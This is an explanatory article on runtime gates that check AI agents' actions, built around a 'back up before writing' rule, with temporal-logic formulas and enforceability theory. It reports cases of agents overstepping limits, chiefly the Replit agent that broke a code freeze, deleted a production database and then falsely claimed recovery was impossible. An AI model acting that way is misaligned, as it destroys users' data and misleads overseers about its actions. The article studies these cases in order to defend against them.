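# Runtime enforcement of rules on AI agents' actions: the case of backing up before writing

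## What runtime enforcement is, and why an instruction is not enough

Runtime enforcement is a set of techniques for making a program follow a stated rule while it runs. A separate component checks each step the program is about to take against the rule and intervenes before a forbidden step takes effect. The techniques grew out of computer security and formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and prove what programs do. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys their use on AI systems, which at the time meant mostly programs that learn by trial and error to play games or steer robots. Agents built on language models are a newer subject. They edit files, run commands and change databases for a user, and a single step can destroy a lot of data.

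### How an agent acts, and where a gate sits

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file on its own. An agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions to complete a task. In the usual design, the model chooses the actions and ordinary software around it carries them out. That software gives the model the task and a list of tools, each with a name and the inputs it needs. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model's output contains no tool request, or the software or the user stops it.

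Suppose a user asks an agent to change the port number of a web application from 8080 to 9090.

1. The software sends the model the user's request and the list of tools.
2. The model outputs a request to read the file `settings.yaml`. The software opens the file and returns its contents to the model.
3. The model outputs a second request: in `settings.yaml`, replace `port: 8080` with `port: 9090`. The file on disk is still the same as before. So far the edit is only text.
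4. The software interprets the request and writes the new contents to disk. Unless a copy exists somewhere, the old contents are now gone.
5. The software reports success to the model, which outputs a closing message for the user.

A check belongs between steps 3 and 4. By then the request specifies the tool, the file and the new text, so the check can inspect them, and the file still has its old contents.

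A *trace* is the sequence of actions and results in one run, where an action is any step with an effect outside the model, such as a tool call, a shell command or a database query. The trace above has two actions, a read and an edit. A *rule* divides traces into those that follow it and those that break it. The trace above follows the rule "read a file before editing it" but breaks the rule "never edit `settings.yaml`". A *monitor* is a component that checks whether a trace follows a rule. A *gate* is a monitor that makes this check before an action takes effect and can stop or change the action.

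A gate can be described as a function that takes the trace so far, *t*, and the proposed action, *a*, and returns a verdict: allow *a*, block it, or replace it with something else. Some gates can ignore *t*. For example, a gate that blocks all edits to `settings.yaml` needs only the file name in the current request. A gate that allows an edit only after a backup needs *t* to check whether the backup happened earlier in the run. Most of the interesting rules depend on earlier events in this way.

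Könighofer and colleagues describe two positions for such a component, which their field calls a shield. A post-shield checks the action the agent has selected and replaces it if it is unsafe. A pre-shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. The closest equivalent to a pre-shield for a language-model agent is the tool list, since the software can leave out a tool that deletes tables. This works as long as each tool does one narrow job. But many agents also have a shell, a tool that accepts any command the operating system understands. Nobody can remove all the unsafe commands in advance, so each command has to be checked after the agent proposes it.

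This setting is easier than the survey's in one respect, because the gate usually has time to decide. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield for a physical system must decide at once because it cannot halt the environment. A robot arm, for example, keeps moving while the shield computes. A file usually stays unchanged while a gate takes two seconds to decide or waits an hour for a human.

### Training, prompting, proof and logs

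There are other ways to make an agent follow a rule, and each acts at a different point.

Training changes the model itself so that it breaks rules less often, which is useful, but violations remain possible. The survey by Könighofer and colleagues compares training with shielding in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. If developers build the rule into the reward, the trained agent minimises the risk of breaking it. If they put a shield around the agent, the rule is guaranteed to hold while the shield stays in place, provided that the shield's model of the environment captures everything relevant to safety. The survey also reviews other data-driven safety methods, such as better training data and the detection of unusual inputs, and concludes that none gives a strict guarantee. Like testing, these methods can reveal failures but cannot show that none remain. The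 survey covers older kinds of agent, but this argument does not depend on the kind of agent.

An instruction in a prompt changes what the model reads. It takes almost no effort to write, and it can express wishes that no program could check, such as "stay polite to the customer". But the instruction is in the same input as the task, the files and the error messages, which all influence the output. Nothing in the software makes the agent follow the instruction at step 4.

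Verifying a program before it runs means proving that every possible run keeps the rule. Engineers do this for some conventional programs. Könighofer and colleagues rule it out for learning systems, whose behaviour is not known in advance and is often random, so nobody could verify such a system upfront even if it were safe. But a gate can be a short conventional program, so people can test it or prove things about it without understanding the model.

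Reviewing logs applies the same monitor to the same trace, but later. If the log is complete, the review finds the same violations a gate would have found, and it is a good way to discover badly written rules. But if an agent overwrote a file without backing it up, the review finds the violation only after the original contents are lost.

Training and prompting are still useful alongside a gate, because an agent that keeps proposing forbidden actions will get little work done, however well the gate works. But a data owner also needs to know which of these measures to rely on when the agent makes a bad choice. An incident from 2025 shows fairly clearly whether one of them is reliable in that situation.

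### The Replit incident of July 2025

Replit is a Californian company whose browser-based platform lets people build software by describing it to an agent, a practice known as vibe coding. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent nine days using Replit to build an application around a database of business contacts, and posted about it on X as he went. The Stack reported that the agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit at the time used a single database for preview, testing and production, meaning the live data that an application's users depend on. SaaStr later conceded, in *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, that it had never thought the preview and development databases would be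 the same.

Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes to code or data. On 18 July he announced that the agent had deleted the production database anyway. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces his posts and the agent's replies from his screenshots. In those replies, the agent quoted the directive as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", said it had run `npm run db:push` without asking, and put the loss at the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. In many JavaScript projects, a script with that name changes the tables in a database to match the definitions in the code, and it may drop tables or columns even though the command doesn't contain the word "delete".

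The agent then falsely told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases, that recovery was impossible, and that it had destroyed all versions. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation had already described the feature and explicitly included database changes.

Reports agree that the data came back but differ on who recovered it. Fortune wrote that Lemkin recovered it manually. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that Replit confirmed a restore from backup, and a Fast Company passage quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. These accounts may describe the same event, in which a user pressed a button that the company had built.

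Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed part of this account on X on 20 July. He wrote that the agent, while in development, had deleted data from the production database, and that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He also confirmed that backups existed, with a one-click restore for the whole project, and that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. He acknowledged the "pain" that users had with code freezes, but did not confirm what Lemkin typed and when.

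The rest comes from Lemkin, and part of it only from the agent's own messages. The Stack noted that he never posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and thought "production" was a rather grand word for a quickly built test project. The best-known detail, that he gave the order eleven times in capital letters, is also less certain than it seems. SaaStr says the eleven warnings were about the code freeze. In The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), the same remark comes from a video and follows a complaint about 4,000 fictional people whom the agent had added to a database.

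The agent's "confession" deserves particular caution. When asked to explain itself, the agent produced text about having "panicked" at empty query results, and much of the press coverage repeated this as testimony. A model asked for reasons will output plausible ones, whatever actually led to the command. The same agent had also just produced a confident but false account of the rollback function. Masad confirmed the deletion, but not the exact command or the supposed motive.

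Masad announced several changes in his reply: automatic separation of development and production databases, staging environments for testing, a fix that would make the agent search Replit's documentation, and a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without risk to their code. He also promised Lemkin a refund and, NDTV reported, a postmortem. Lemkin called the changes "mega improvements", but he remained unconvinced about the freeze. On 20 July he had tried to impose another one and, by his account, the agent broke it within seconds. He wrote that there was no way to enforce a code freeze in applications like Replit, and SaaStr's later article expressed doubt that a planning mode would change that.

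The freeze was an input to the agent's choice, and nothing outside the agent checked the action it chose. Most of the disputes over detail do not affect this narrow point. Once the model had produced the command, the platform ran it with access to live data. Lemkin's wording may have been clumsy, or the agent may have lost the instruction among nine days of conversation. In either case, a gate that recorded only that the freeze was on could have refused every command that could change the database until the user lifted the freeze.

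Replit's eventual remedy does act outside the agent. According to Replit's current documentation, *Development and production*, the agent cannot modify the production database and can read it only through a read-only copy. This is blunter than a gate that checks the trace, because it removes write access altogether, but it is probably the better tool for this accident. The agent can still affect live data when a user publishes an application, because its changes to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables and columns, carry over to production. Replit flags changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves. This safeguard depends on the user's attention. If the user overlooks the request to confirm that a column has only been renamed, the data in it is lost.

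### The backup rule

Separation of this kind suits an agent that doesn't need to work with live data. But much useful work requires changing important data, so the owner needs a rule that permits writing under a condition. The backup rule is a simple example. It allows an agent to write to data only after a successful backup of that data. Replit gives its human users similar advice, to back up important data before removing a production database, but nothing enforces it, just as nothing enforced Lemkin's freeze.

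The backup rule and the freeze protect against different things. The deletion at Replit broke the freeze but may well have complied with the backup rule, since a rollback worked. The backup rule is meant to make a foolish write reversible, not to prevent it, and whether it succeeds depends on the backup. In 2026, an agent deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS and the backups stored with it.

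To judge the rule, a reader needs to know what counts as a write, as the same data and as a successful backup. The rule must also be one that a gate can enforce by checking actions as they arrive. This is possible if the rule is a safety property, meaning that every violation occurs at a definite point in the trace. The gate needs a defined response to a write that has no backup, and it must detect every write, including those that reach the data by a route other than the expected tool. It may also be wrong about whether one file is a copy of another, and the agent will sometimes respond to a refusal by looking for a different command with the same effect.

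## Stating the backup rule exactly

"Back up before writing" is clear enough as advice to a person, but it is too loose for a gate that has to return a verdict on every write. Suppose an agent backs up `report.txt`, edits it, and edits it again an hour later. The backup came before the second edit, but it lacks what the first edit added. Whether the second edit breaks the rule depends on what the owner meant.

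Under the weak reading, an agent may write to an item only if a successful backup of that item came at some earlier point in the run. Under the strong reading, the agent must also not have written to the item since that backup. The weak reading preserves the contents that the item had when the run began, because the first write has to wait for a backup. The strong reading preserves every version that the agent overwrites. (Both claims assume that a later backup does not replace an earlier copy.)

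The strong reading requires one backup per write instead of one per item. That is probably more than the user needs for a ten-minute task whose result will be kept or discarded as a whole. But the weak reading gives very little protection over a long project. In Lemkin's nine days with Replit's agent, one backup on the first day would have satisfied the weak reading for every later write, and restoring that copy on the last day would have erased more than a week of his work.

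### The readings as formulas

Past-time temporal logic is a notation for rules about what has happened so far. It treats a trace as a row of numbered steps, each with a set of facts that are true at that step. The backup rule needs two kinds of fact. `write(f)` is true when the agent writes to item *f*, which includes deleting or emptying it. `backup_ok(f)` is true when a backup of *f* finishes successfully. The two readings are then:

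- weak: `write(f) → P backup_ok(f)`
- strong: `write(f) → Y(¬write(f) S backup_ok(f))`

A trace follows the rule if the formula is true at every step and for every item *f*. The operators have these meanings:

| Operator | In words | True at step *i* when |
|---|---|---|
| `¬p` | not *p* | *p* is false at *i* |
| `p → q` | if *p*, then *q* | *p* is false at *i*, or *q* is true at *i* |
| `P p` | previously *p* | *p* is true at some step up to and including *i* |
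| `Y p` | *p* at the previous step | *i* is greater than 1 and *p* is true at *i* − 1 |
| `p S q` | *p* since *q* | *q* is true at some step *j* up to and including *i*, and *p* is true at every step after *j* up to and including *i* |

The definitions come from *First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs*, by Havelund, Peled and Ulus, which uses a circled minus sign for `Y`. Its opening example applies the same pair of formulas to closing files. The weak form lets a program close a file only if it opened the file before, and the strict form also requires that it has not closed the file since. The weak form is a common pattern, and *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (2012) gives it as the way to write "a before b" in this logic.

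In the strong formula, `¬write(f) S backup_ok(f)` is true when a backup of *f* has succeeded and no write to *f* has followed it. A write to *f* makes this expression false at that same step, so testing it there would block every write. `Y` moves the test to the previous step. The strong reading therefore requires a backup before the first write to *f* and another between any two writes to *f*.

Small differences between operators can make the rule ineffective. Havelund and Roşu's *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* also defines a looser "since", which is also true when *p* has held at every step so far and *q* has never happened. With that operator, an agent could make its first write to almost any file without a backup, because "no write so far" would be enough. The paper also treats `Y` differently at step 1, giving `Y p` the value of *p* at that step. This doesn't affect the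 backup rule as long as no single step both writes to an item and finishes a backup of it.

### One trace under both readings

Take a run with two existing files, `a` and `b`, and a file `c` that does not exist yet.

| Step | What happens | Weak reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a backup of `a` succeeds | follows | follows |
| 2 | the agent writes to `a` | follows | follows |
| 3 | the agent writes to `b` | breaks | breaks |
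| 4 | the agent writes to `a` again | follows | breaks |
| 5 | the agent requests a backup of `b`, which fails | follows | follows |
| 6 | the agent writes to `b` | breaks | breaks |
| 7 | the agent writes to the new file `c` | breaks | breaks |

Steps 1 and 5 contain no write, so both formulas are true there. At step 2 the backup of `a` has just succeeded, which satisfies both. At step 3 there has been no backup of `b`, and the backup of `a` doesn't count.

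The readings give different results only at step 4. `P backup_ok(a)` is still true because of the backup at step 1, and will stay true for the rest of the run. Under the strong reading, `Y` moves the test to step 3, where `¬write(a) S backup_ok(a)` must be true. It is false because the write at step 2 came after the only successful backup of `a`. If the second edit goes ahead, the content that the first edit put into `a` is lost.

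The table gives a separate verdict for each step, as if every write goes ahead. The write at step 3 breaks the rule for the whole trace, and no later step can undo that. A gate would have stopped that write, so it would be missing from the trace, but the other verdicts would be the same.

### Success, not request

If the rule used `backup_req(f)`, which is true when the agent requests a backup, instead of `backup_ok(f)`, step 6 would pass under both readings because the agent requested a backup of `b` at step 5. No copy of `b` exists, so the write would erase its old contents. This mistake is easy to make because a log of tool calls shows the request immediately but the outcome only in the output.

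Agents can carry on after a precondition fails. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *VIGIL*, a monitor for skills, which are reusable bundles of instructions and tools. A skill for the data platform Databricks told the agent to stop immediately if the command-line program was missing or older than a certain version. The agent ran the version check, got a result that did not match, and ran Databricks commands anyway. Stubs that only logged the calls stood in for the real programs, so the commands did no harm. The run would have satisfied a rule that required only a version check before each command, but it broke the rule that Li and colleagues applied, which required a *successful* check.

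Several rule languages for agents therefore let rules refer to the outcomes of calls. In VIGIL, every event has a status, success or error, that a rule can check. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, attach conditions to the output of the earlier call. In their retail example, an agent may look up an order only after a call that identifies the customer, and that call does not count if it returned "user not found" or if the order belongs to someone else. *MENTOR* (2026) also uses temporal logic, both for the order of tool calls and for restrictions that follow from their outputs.

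Writes need the opposite treatment. A gate has to allow or block a write before it has any result, so `write(f)` can only mean the attempt. An attempt that ends in an error should still count as a write, because the command may have emptied the file before it failed.

A backup that runs in the background can finish after a write that it doesn't include. Suppose `a` has a fresh backup and the agent starts a second one. During the copying, the agent writes to `a`, as the first backup permits, and then the second backup finishes. The trace now shows a successful backup after the latest write, but the second copy may hold the text from before that write. The strong reading still allows the next write. To prevent this, the software around the agent can delay writes to a file during copying, or record `backup_ok(a)` only if the file did not change while it was being copied.

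### Files that do not exist yet

At step 7 the agent creates `c`, which breaks the rule under either reading and harms nobody, because there are no old contents to lose. Worse, the agent has no way to comply. It cannot back up a file that doesn't exist, and it cannot create the file without a backup. The rule needs an exemption:

`write(f) ∧ exists(f) → Y(¬write(f) S backup_ok(f))`

Here `∧` means "and", and `exists(f)` is true if *f* exists just before the write. Step 7 now passes, but a second write to `c` does not, because by then the file exists and has contents the agent could destroy.

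Unlike the other predicates, which concern the history of the run, `exists(f)` concerns the current state of the disk, so the gate can look it up. The language of Kamath and colleagues allows such lookups, and their retail rule uses one to test whether an order exists. The gate should get the answer from the file system, not from the agent. Li and colleagues report a run in which an agent overwrote an existing `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions for coding agents, despite a "never overwrite" rule in a Microsoft skill. The exemption for new files also means that deletion must count as a write. Otherwise an agent could delete `b` without a backup and then create a "new" file with the same name, and the gate would allow both steps.

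An owner may think it excessive to back up scratch files that the agent made a minute ago. A wider exemption could cover every file created during the run. But it would also cover a report that the user asked for, and the agent's next edit could then destroy an afternoon's work with no backup.

All these formulas apply to the trace as the software records it, and the same run can be recorded in more than one way. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes an agent that acquires a resource and hands it to a sub-agent. One log may place the release of the resource before the sub-agent starts, and another may place it after the sub-agent has finished. Only the first log satisfies the rule that a resource must be released before it is acquired again. Similarly, many programs save a document by writing a temporary file and renaming it over the old one. If the software classifies renaming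 as harmless, the old contents disappear without any `write` to the document in the trace.

### One small machine per file

A gate does not need to search the whole trace at every write. `p S q` is true at a step if *q* is true there, or if *p* is true there and `p S q` was true at the step before. For the strong reading, this means that a single yes-or-no value per file is enough. Call it `saved(f)`. It starts as false, and after each step the gate updates it:

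`new saved(f) = backup_ok(f) or (not write(f) and old saved(f))`

A write to an existing file passes exactly when the old value is true. The result is an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them:

```
                   backup_ok(f)
            +----------------------->+
            |                        |
start --> UNSAVED                  SAVED
            |                        |
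            +<-----------------------+
                write(f): allowed

In UNSAVED, a write to an existing f breaks the rule.
Every other event leaves the state as it is.
```

A failed backup counts as one of the "other events", which assumes that the failed attempt did not damage an earlier copy. The automaton for the weak reading is the same but without the lower arrow, so a file that reaches SAVED stays there.

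Havelund and Roşu give a general method for turning a past-time formula into such a checker. The generated program stores the value of each part of the formula at the current and the previous step. Its running time is proportional to the length of the trace, and its memory use is constant. The strong formula without the exemption has six distinct parts, so their method would need twelve bits for one file.

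With several files, a single automaton gives wrong answers. The backup of `a` at step 1 would put the automaton in SAVED, and if the agent wrote to `b` next, that write would pass without a backup of `b`. Each file needs its own copy of the state. We can picture this as cutting the trace into one slice per file and running a fresh automaton on each. In the example, the slice for `a` has a successful backup and two writes, the slice for `b` has a write, a failed backup and another write, and the slice for `c` has one write. *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* (2011) develops the theory of such slices. Because the files aren't known in advance, its algorithm reads the trace once, as it arrives, and creates new records as new names appear.

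The amount of memory the gate needs now depends on the run. *Efficient runtime verification of first order temporal properties* notes that checking a rule without data values takes a fixed amount of memory, while checking a rule about named items may require storing more and more names as the trace grows. This is hardly a problem for one agent. The gate can keep a set of the files currently in SAVED, adding a file when its backup succeeds and removing it when the agent writes to it. In the worked trace, the set contains `a` after step 1 and is empty from step 2 onwards.

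The choice of what *f* stands for matters more than the memory. If *f* is a whole database, changing any row moves the database to UNSAVED, and the strong reading requires a full backup before the next change. If *f* is a table, a change to one table leaves the others in SAVED, but a command that alters ten tables counts as ten writes, and the gate must check that all ten are in SAVED before it lets the command run.

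### The softbot and the tape

The problem is older than language models. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, asked how a software agent could obey orders without causing harm in the process. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law forbidding robots to injure human beings. In one scenario, a user tells a softbot, or software robot, to bring disk utilisation below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without first backing them up to tape.

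Weld and Etzioni worked in classical planning, where a program computes a sequence of actions from a description of the world and a list of each action's effects. They assumed that the description is complete and correct, that every action has predictable effects, and that nothing except the agent changes the world. To this they added a constraint, `dont-disturb(C)`, where *C* is a logical sentence that the agent must not make false. For the softbot it is:

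`dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))`

The sign `∨` means "or", and the constraint applies to every file *f*. Deleting a file makes the second half false, which is allowed only if the first half is true.

The formal definition compares each moment of the plan with the start. Let *W*₀ describe the world before the plan *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, and let *W*ⱼ describe it after action *A*ⱼ. The plan satisfies `dont-disturb(C)` if, for every *j* from 1 to *n* and every substitution *θ*:

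if *W*₀ ⊨ *Cθ*, then *W*ⱼ ⊨ *Cθ*

A substitution replaces the variables with particular names, for example *f* with `paper.tex`, and ⊨ means that the sentence on the right follows from the description on the left. The definition counts only new damage, so if the constraint is that a person's files stay unreadable to others, and one of them is readable at the start, the agent need not protect that one. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every constraint of this kind, so these constraints can never contradict each other. The agent may also delete a file that it creates during the plan, because it was neither a file nor on tape at the start.

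The planner tests each action before adding it to the plan. Suppose it considers `rm paper.tex`, a command that deletes the file and so has the effect `¬isa(paper.tex, file)`. A function called `violation` works out when this effect would break the constraint, and returns `¬written.to.tape(paper.tex)`. In other words, the deletion does harm if the file is not on tape. The planner then has four possible repairs:

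1. *Disavow* the threat, if the effect was already true at the start. This fails, because `paper.tex` does exist at the start.
2. *Confront* it, if the effect occurs only under some condition, by making sure that the condition is false. A command that replaces its target only if the target exists would allow this, for instance, since the planner could pick an unused name. But `rm` deletes unconditionally.
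3. *Evade* it, by arranging that the harmful condition will not hold after the action. Here the planner adds a new subgoal, to have `paper.tex` on tape by the time `rm` runs, and so archives the file first.
4. *Refuse* to add the action, and look for another way to free disk space.

That leaves archiving the file or not deleting it. `dont-disturb` overrides the user's orders, so if the softbot can neither archive the documents nor free the space another way, it must refuse the request.

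Weld and Etzioni also defined a milder constraint, `restore(C)`, for conditions that the agent may change as long as it restores them afterwards. It compares only the start and end of the plan, and the user's goal overrides it if the goal requires *C* to be false. With `restore(compressed(f))`, the agent may decompress a file to print it but should compress it again afterwards. The planner first finds a plan for the goal, then adds clean-up steps, and gives up on any that it cannot achieve. Weld and Etzioni observed that cleaning up is often easy because most actions have an inverse, as compressing does. Deleting a document, however, can be reversed only if a copy exists.

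The constraint does not protect a file's contents when the agent overwrites the file instead of deleting it. Suppose the softbot frees space by replacing the text of `paper.tex` with a single blank line. The contents are lost, but `isa(paper.tex, file)` is still true, so the constraint holds, `violation` returns "false" and the planner makes no repair. A related gap can arise when the agent archives a file, edits it and then deletes it. The planner detects a violation only if the description of the edit lists `¬written.to.tape(f)` among its effects.

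A constraint that mentions versions would catch the overwriting: `dont-disturb(contents(f, v) ∨ on.tape(f, v))`, where *v* is a particular version of the text. If the agent overwrites the original version without a tape copy, both halves become false for that version. A version that the agent wrote itself is not protected because it did not exist at the start, so the repaired constraint preserves the same versions as the weak reading of the backup rule. Protecting every intermediate version, as the strong reading does, would require a definition that compares each moment with the one before it.

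`dont-disturb` is a rule about states of the world that a planner satisfies before anything happens, while the backup rule is about the order of events, and a gate applies it as they happen. The contrast isn't absolute, because `saved(f)` is itself a kind of state, which the gate builds up from events. Barke and Murali see good reasons to prefer specifications about states where they fit, mainly the tools available for them, but doubt that one description of the state can always cover agents that divide up their work as they go. The planner needs a list of every action's effects in advance, and nobody has one for arbitrary shell commands. The gate has to identify which files a command would write to, but it needs no model of the rest of the world and no plan from the agent. Because it doesn't check later steps in advance, it may approve nine steps of a task and then have to stop the tenth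 because it is a deletion.

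## Which rules can be enforced by watching actions

A gate has access only to the trace so far and the proposed action. Even with better engineering, it cannot enforce rules that depend on what the agent will do next, or on what the agent would have done with different files. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) is the standard account of this limit. It covers every mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops the program when the next step would break a rule, including firewalls and most access checks in operating systems.

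### From three premises to safety

Schneider allows infinite traces as well as finite ones, since some programs, such as servers, have no planned end. For a trace *σ*, let *σ*[..*i*] be its first *i* steps. For a finite trace *τ*, let *τσ* be the trace that begins with *τ* and continues with *σ*. The argument puts three conditions on any rule that a watching mechanism can enforce:

1. The mechanism sees only one run. The rule must therefore come down to a test *P* on single traces, and a program follows the rule if *P*(*σ*) is true for every trace *σ* that the program can produce.
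2. The mechanism cannot see the future. If the trace so far breaks the rule, the mechanism can't let it pass in the hope of a later repair, because the run may end right there. A trace that breaks the rule must therefore go on breaking it: if *P*(*τ*) is false, then *P*(*τσ*) is false for every *σ*.
3. The mechanism has to reject after finitely many steps. If *P*(*σ*) is false, then *P*(*σ*[..*i*]) must be false for some *i*.

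A rule that every run must contain at least as many backups as writes fails the condition about the future, because a write without a backup breaks the rule and a backup at the next step repairs it. The rule "Do not retry a failed backup forever" fails the condition about finite rejection, because only an endless run breaks it.

Suppose a trace *σ* breaks a rule that meets all the conditions. Rejection takes finitely many steps, so some beginning *σ*[..*i*] already breaks the rule. No later step can repair it, so every continuation of *σ*[..*i*] breaks the rule too. Such a beginning is a *bad prefix*, and a rule is a *safety property* if every trace that breaks it has a bad prefix. Schneider concludes that a watching mechanism can enforce only safety properties, but also points out that there are safety properties no such mechanism can enforce.

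Schneider's mechanism terminates the program, while a gate usually refuses one action and lets the agent carry on. Allowing the mechanism to do either does not change which rules it can enforce. Gates can also be combined, so if one checks the backup rule and another blocks edits to `settings.yaml`, together they enforce both rules.

### The backup rule as a security automaton

Schneider specifies safety properties with *security automata*, which reject a trace when the current state has no transition, or permitted move, for the next input. In Schneider's example, a program may not send messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in the state "no file read". A `FileRead` moves it to the state "file read", which has no transition for `Send`. To enforce the rule, the mechanism runs the automaton alongside the program and feeds it each step the program is about to take. If the automaton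 has a transition for that step, the step goes ahead.

The two-state machine for the backup rule is an automaton of this kind. In UNSAVED it has no transition for a write to an existing file. The shortest bad prefixes of each reading are easy to name:

- Under the weak reading, they end with a write to an existing file *f*, and no backup of *f* has succeeded at any earlier step.
- Under the strong reading, they end with a write to an existing file *f*, and no backup of *f* has succeeded since the start of the run or since the last write to *f*, whichever is later.

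No later backup can undo such a write, so both readings are safety properties.

A security automaton may have infinitely many states, and some safety properties need them. One of Schneider's examples requires a variable to equal the sum of all its earlier values, so a mechanism that checks this has to store an ever larger number. Schneider expected practical rules to need only modest memory, as the backup rule does to store its set of saved files.

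### What one run cannot show

Suppose the owner adds a rule that a backup must reveal nothing to outsiders about the files in it. The software encrypts each backup and uploads it to a storage company, whose staff can see when an upload arrives and how large it is. One trace records a three-megabyte upload at noon. Nobody can tell from this trace alone whether the size reveals anything, because that depends on whether different files would have produced an upload of a different size.

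Rules of this kind concern *information flow*. A classic example is noninterference. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) describes it as the requirement that a low-security observer see exactly what they would have seen without the actions of a high-security agent. In 2008 Clarkson and Schneider named rules that relate several runs *hyperproperties*. These rules fail Schneider's one-run condition, so they are not safety properties.

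Blocking more runs never breaks a safety property, but it can break an information-flow rule, because the remaining runs may show a correlation that the full set did not. For example, if a gate refuses to upload any file that mentions a planned takeover, the storage company's staff can learn from a missing upload which file mentions it.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language-model agents. In its example, a user lets an assistant share when she is free, but not why she is busy. The assistant reads her calendar and offers some of the free slots. Suppose her free slots are the same in two runs, but one busy slot is a confidential interview in the first run and an ordinary meeting in the second. If the assistant offers different free slots because of that difference, it has leaked the reason she is busy. Neither run looks wrong on its own,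 because the assistant offered only free slots in each.

A rule may require two runs with the same permitted information to make the same disclosures. The central theorem of Pandey and colleagues is that a monitor which sees single runs and never raises a false alarm detects no violation of such a rule. Any run makes the same disclosures as itself, so a single run always follows the rule, and an alarm about it is always false. This holds however capable the monitor is. In a test with nine language models as monitors, the models approved almost every action of a constructed example when they judged the actions separately, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together. None of the six existing guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs.

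An owner can still enforce a stricter rule that implies the desired one. *Taint tracking* marks confidential values and follows them as the program copies them, so a gate can block any output that contains one. This prevents direct copying but also blocks some acceptable outputs, and it misses the calendar leak because no confidential value appears in the offered slots. The gate could also block every disclosure after the agent has read anything confidential, which would stop the leak but prevent the assistant from doing nearly all of its job.

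The rule "never write at all" is the extreme case of this approach. Its shortest bad prefixes end with the first write, so it is a safety property, and one state is enough to enforce it. It also implies both readings of the backup rule, since a run without writes cannot contain a write that lacks a backup, but it prevents the agent from doing its job. Schneider makes the same point with a rule that permits no runs.

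A gate has to be *sound*, meaning it never lets through a trace that breaks the rule, and *transparent*, meaning it leaves every trace that follows the rule unchanged. A gate that blocks all writes is sound for the backup rule but not transparent, because it also blocks writes to files with fresh backups.

### Promises and deadlines

A backup is of little use if nobody can restore it, so an owner might require a tested restore at some point after every write. This is a *liveness property*, which *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) defines as a rule that every finite trace can be extended to follow. If 500 steps have passed since the write without a tested restore, the test could still come at step 501. The rule therefore has no bad prefix, so a gate never has grounds to intervene.

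In Schneider's electronic-commerce example, once a customer has paid, the automaton blocks everything the seller might do except deliver the service. It cannot guarantee delivery, because the seller may stop. Similarly, a gate can refuse further writes until the agent has tested a restore of the last file it changed. This rule is a safety property, and for many owners it is probably close enough to a guarantee that every write is tested. The agent can still end a run without testing its last write.

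*Liveness* rules for agents can often be rewritten like this. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes an agent in a security operations centre whose policy requires that an incident ticket exist at every step and that the agent resolve or escalate it before finishing. The paper classes this policy as liveness and notes that CaMeL, an existing system that checks policies while an agent's plan runs, cannot express it naturally. However, if finishing is itself an action that passes through the gate, the violation happens at a definite action, and the gate can refuse that action while the ticket is open. The gate still cannot make the agent work on the ticket.

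*CaMeLoT* checks such policies on the plan before execution and can look for another plan if the first one fails. Schneider's limit does not apply here, because a plan contains information about future steps that a gate lacks. However, the agent must commit to a plan, much as Weld and Etzioni's softbot did.

A rule that a tested restore must follow every write within ten minutes is a safety property, but no gate can enforce it. A violation has a bad prefix that ends when the ten minutes run out, and the clock keeps running even if the gate blocks the agent's next action or terminates the agent. Schneider noticed this with a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. If the limit is a number of execution steps instead, a mechanism can enforce the rule by stopping the program before it takes the last step.

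### Preventable and merely observable events

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turned this observation into a general condition. They divide the events in a trace into *controllable* actions, which the mechanism can prevent, and *only observable* ones, which it can record but not prevent. A clock tick is only observable. Two of their policies look alike but differ in this respect:

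- After a failure, no login may happen for at least three time units.
- After a request, a delivery must follow within three time units, unless the system stops first.

A mechanism can enforce the login policy by counting ticks after each failure and refusing logins until enough have passed. It cannot enforce the delivery policy. After the trace `request, tick, tick, tick`, a delivery could still come in time, so a transparent mechanism has to accept the trace. If the next event is another `tick`, the deadline has passed and the trace breaks the policy, but the mechanism could not prevent that tick. The exception for a system that stops does not help, because the mechanism would have to stop the system before the deadline, which in some runs would block a delivery that was about to arrive.

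According to their theorem, a mechanism can enforce a policy if and only if three conditions hold. Every violation must have a bad prefix that does not end in an only-observable event. An algorithm must be able to decide whether any finite trace has a continuation that follows the policy. And the empty trace must follow the policy, so that the system does not begin in violation. Schneider's argument gave only a necessary condition for enforceability.

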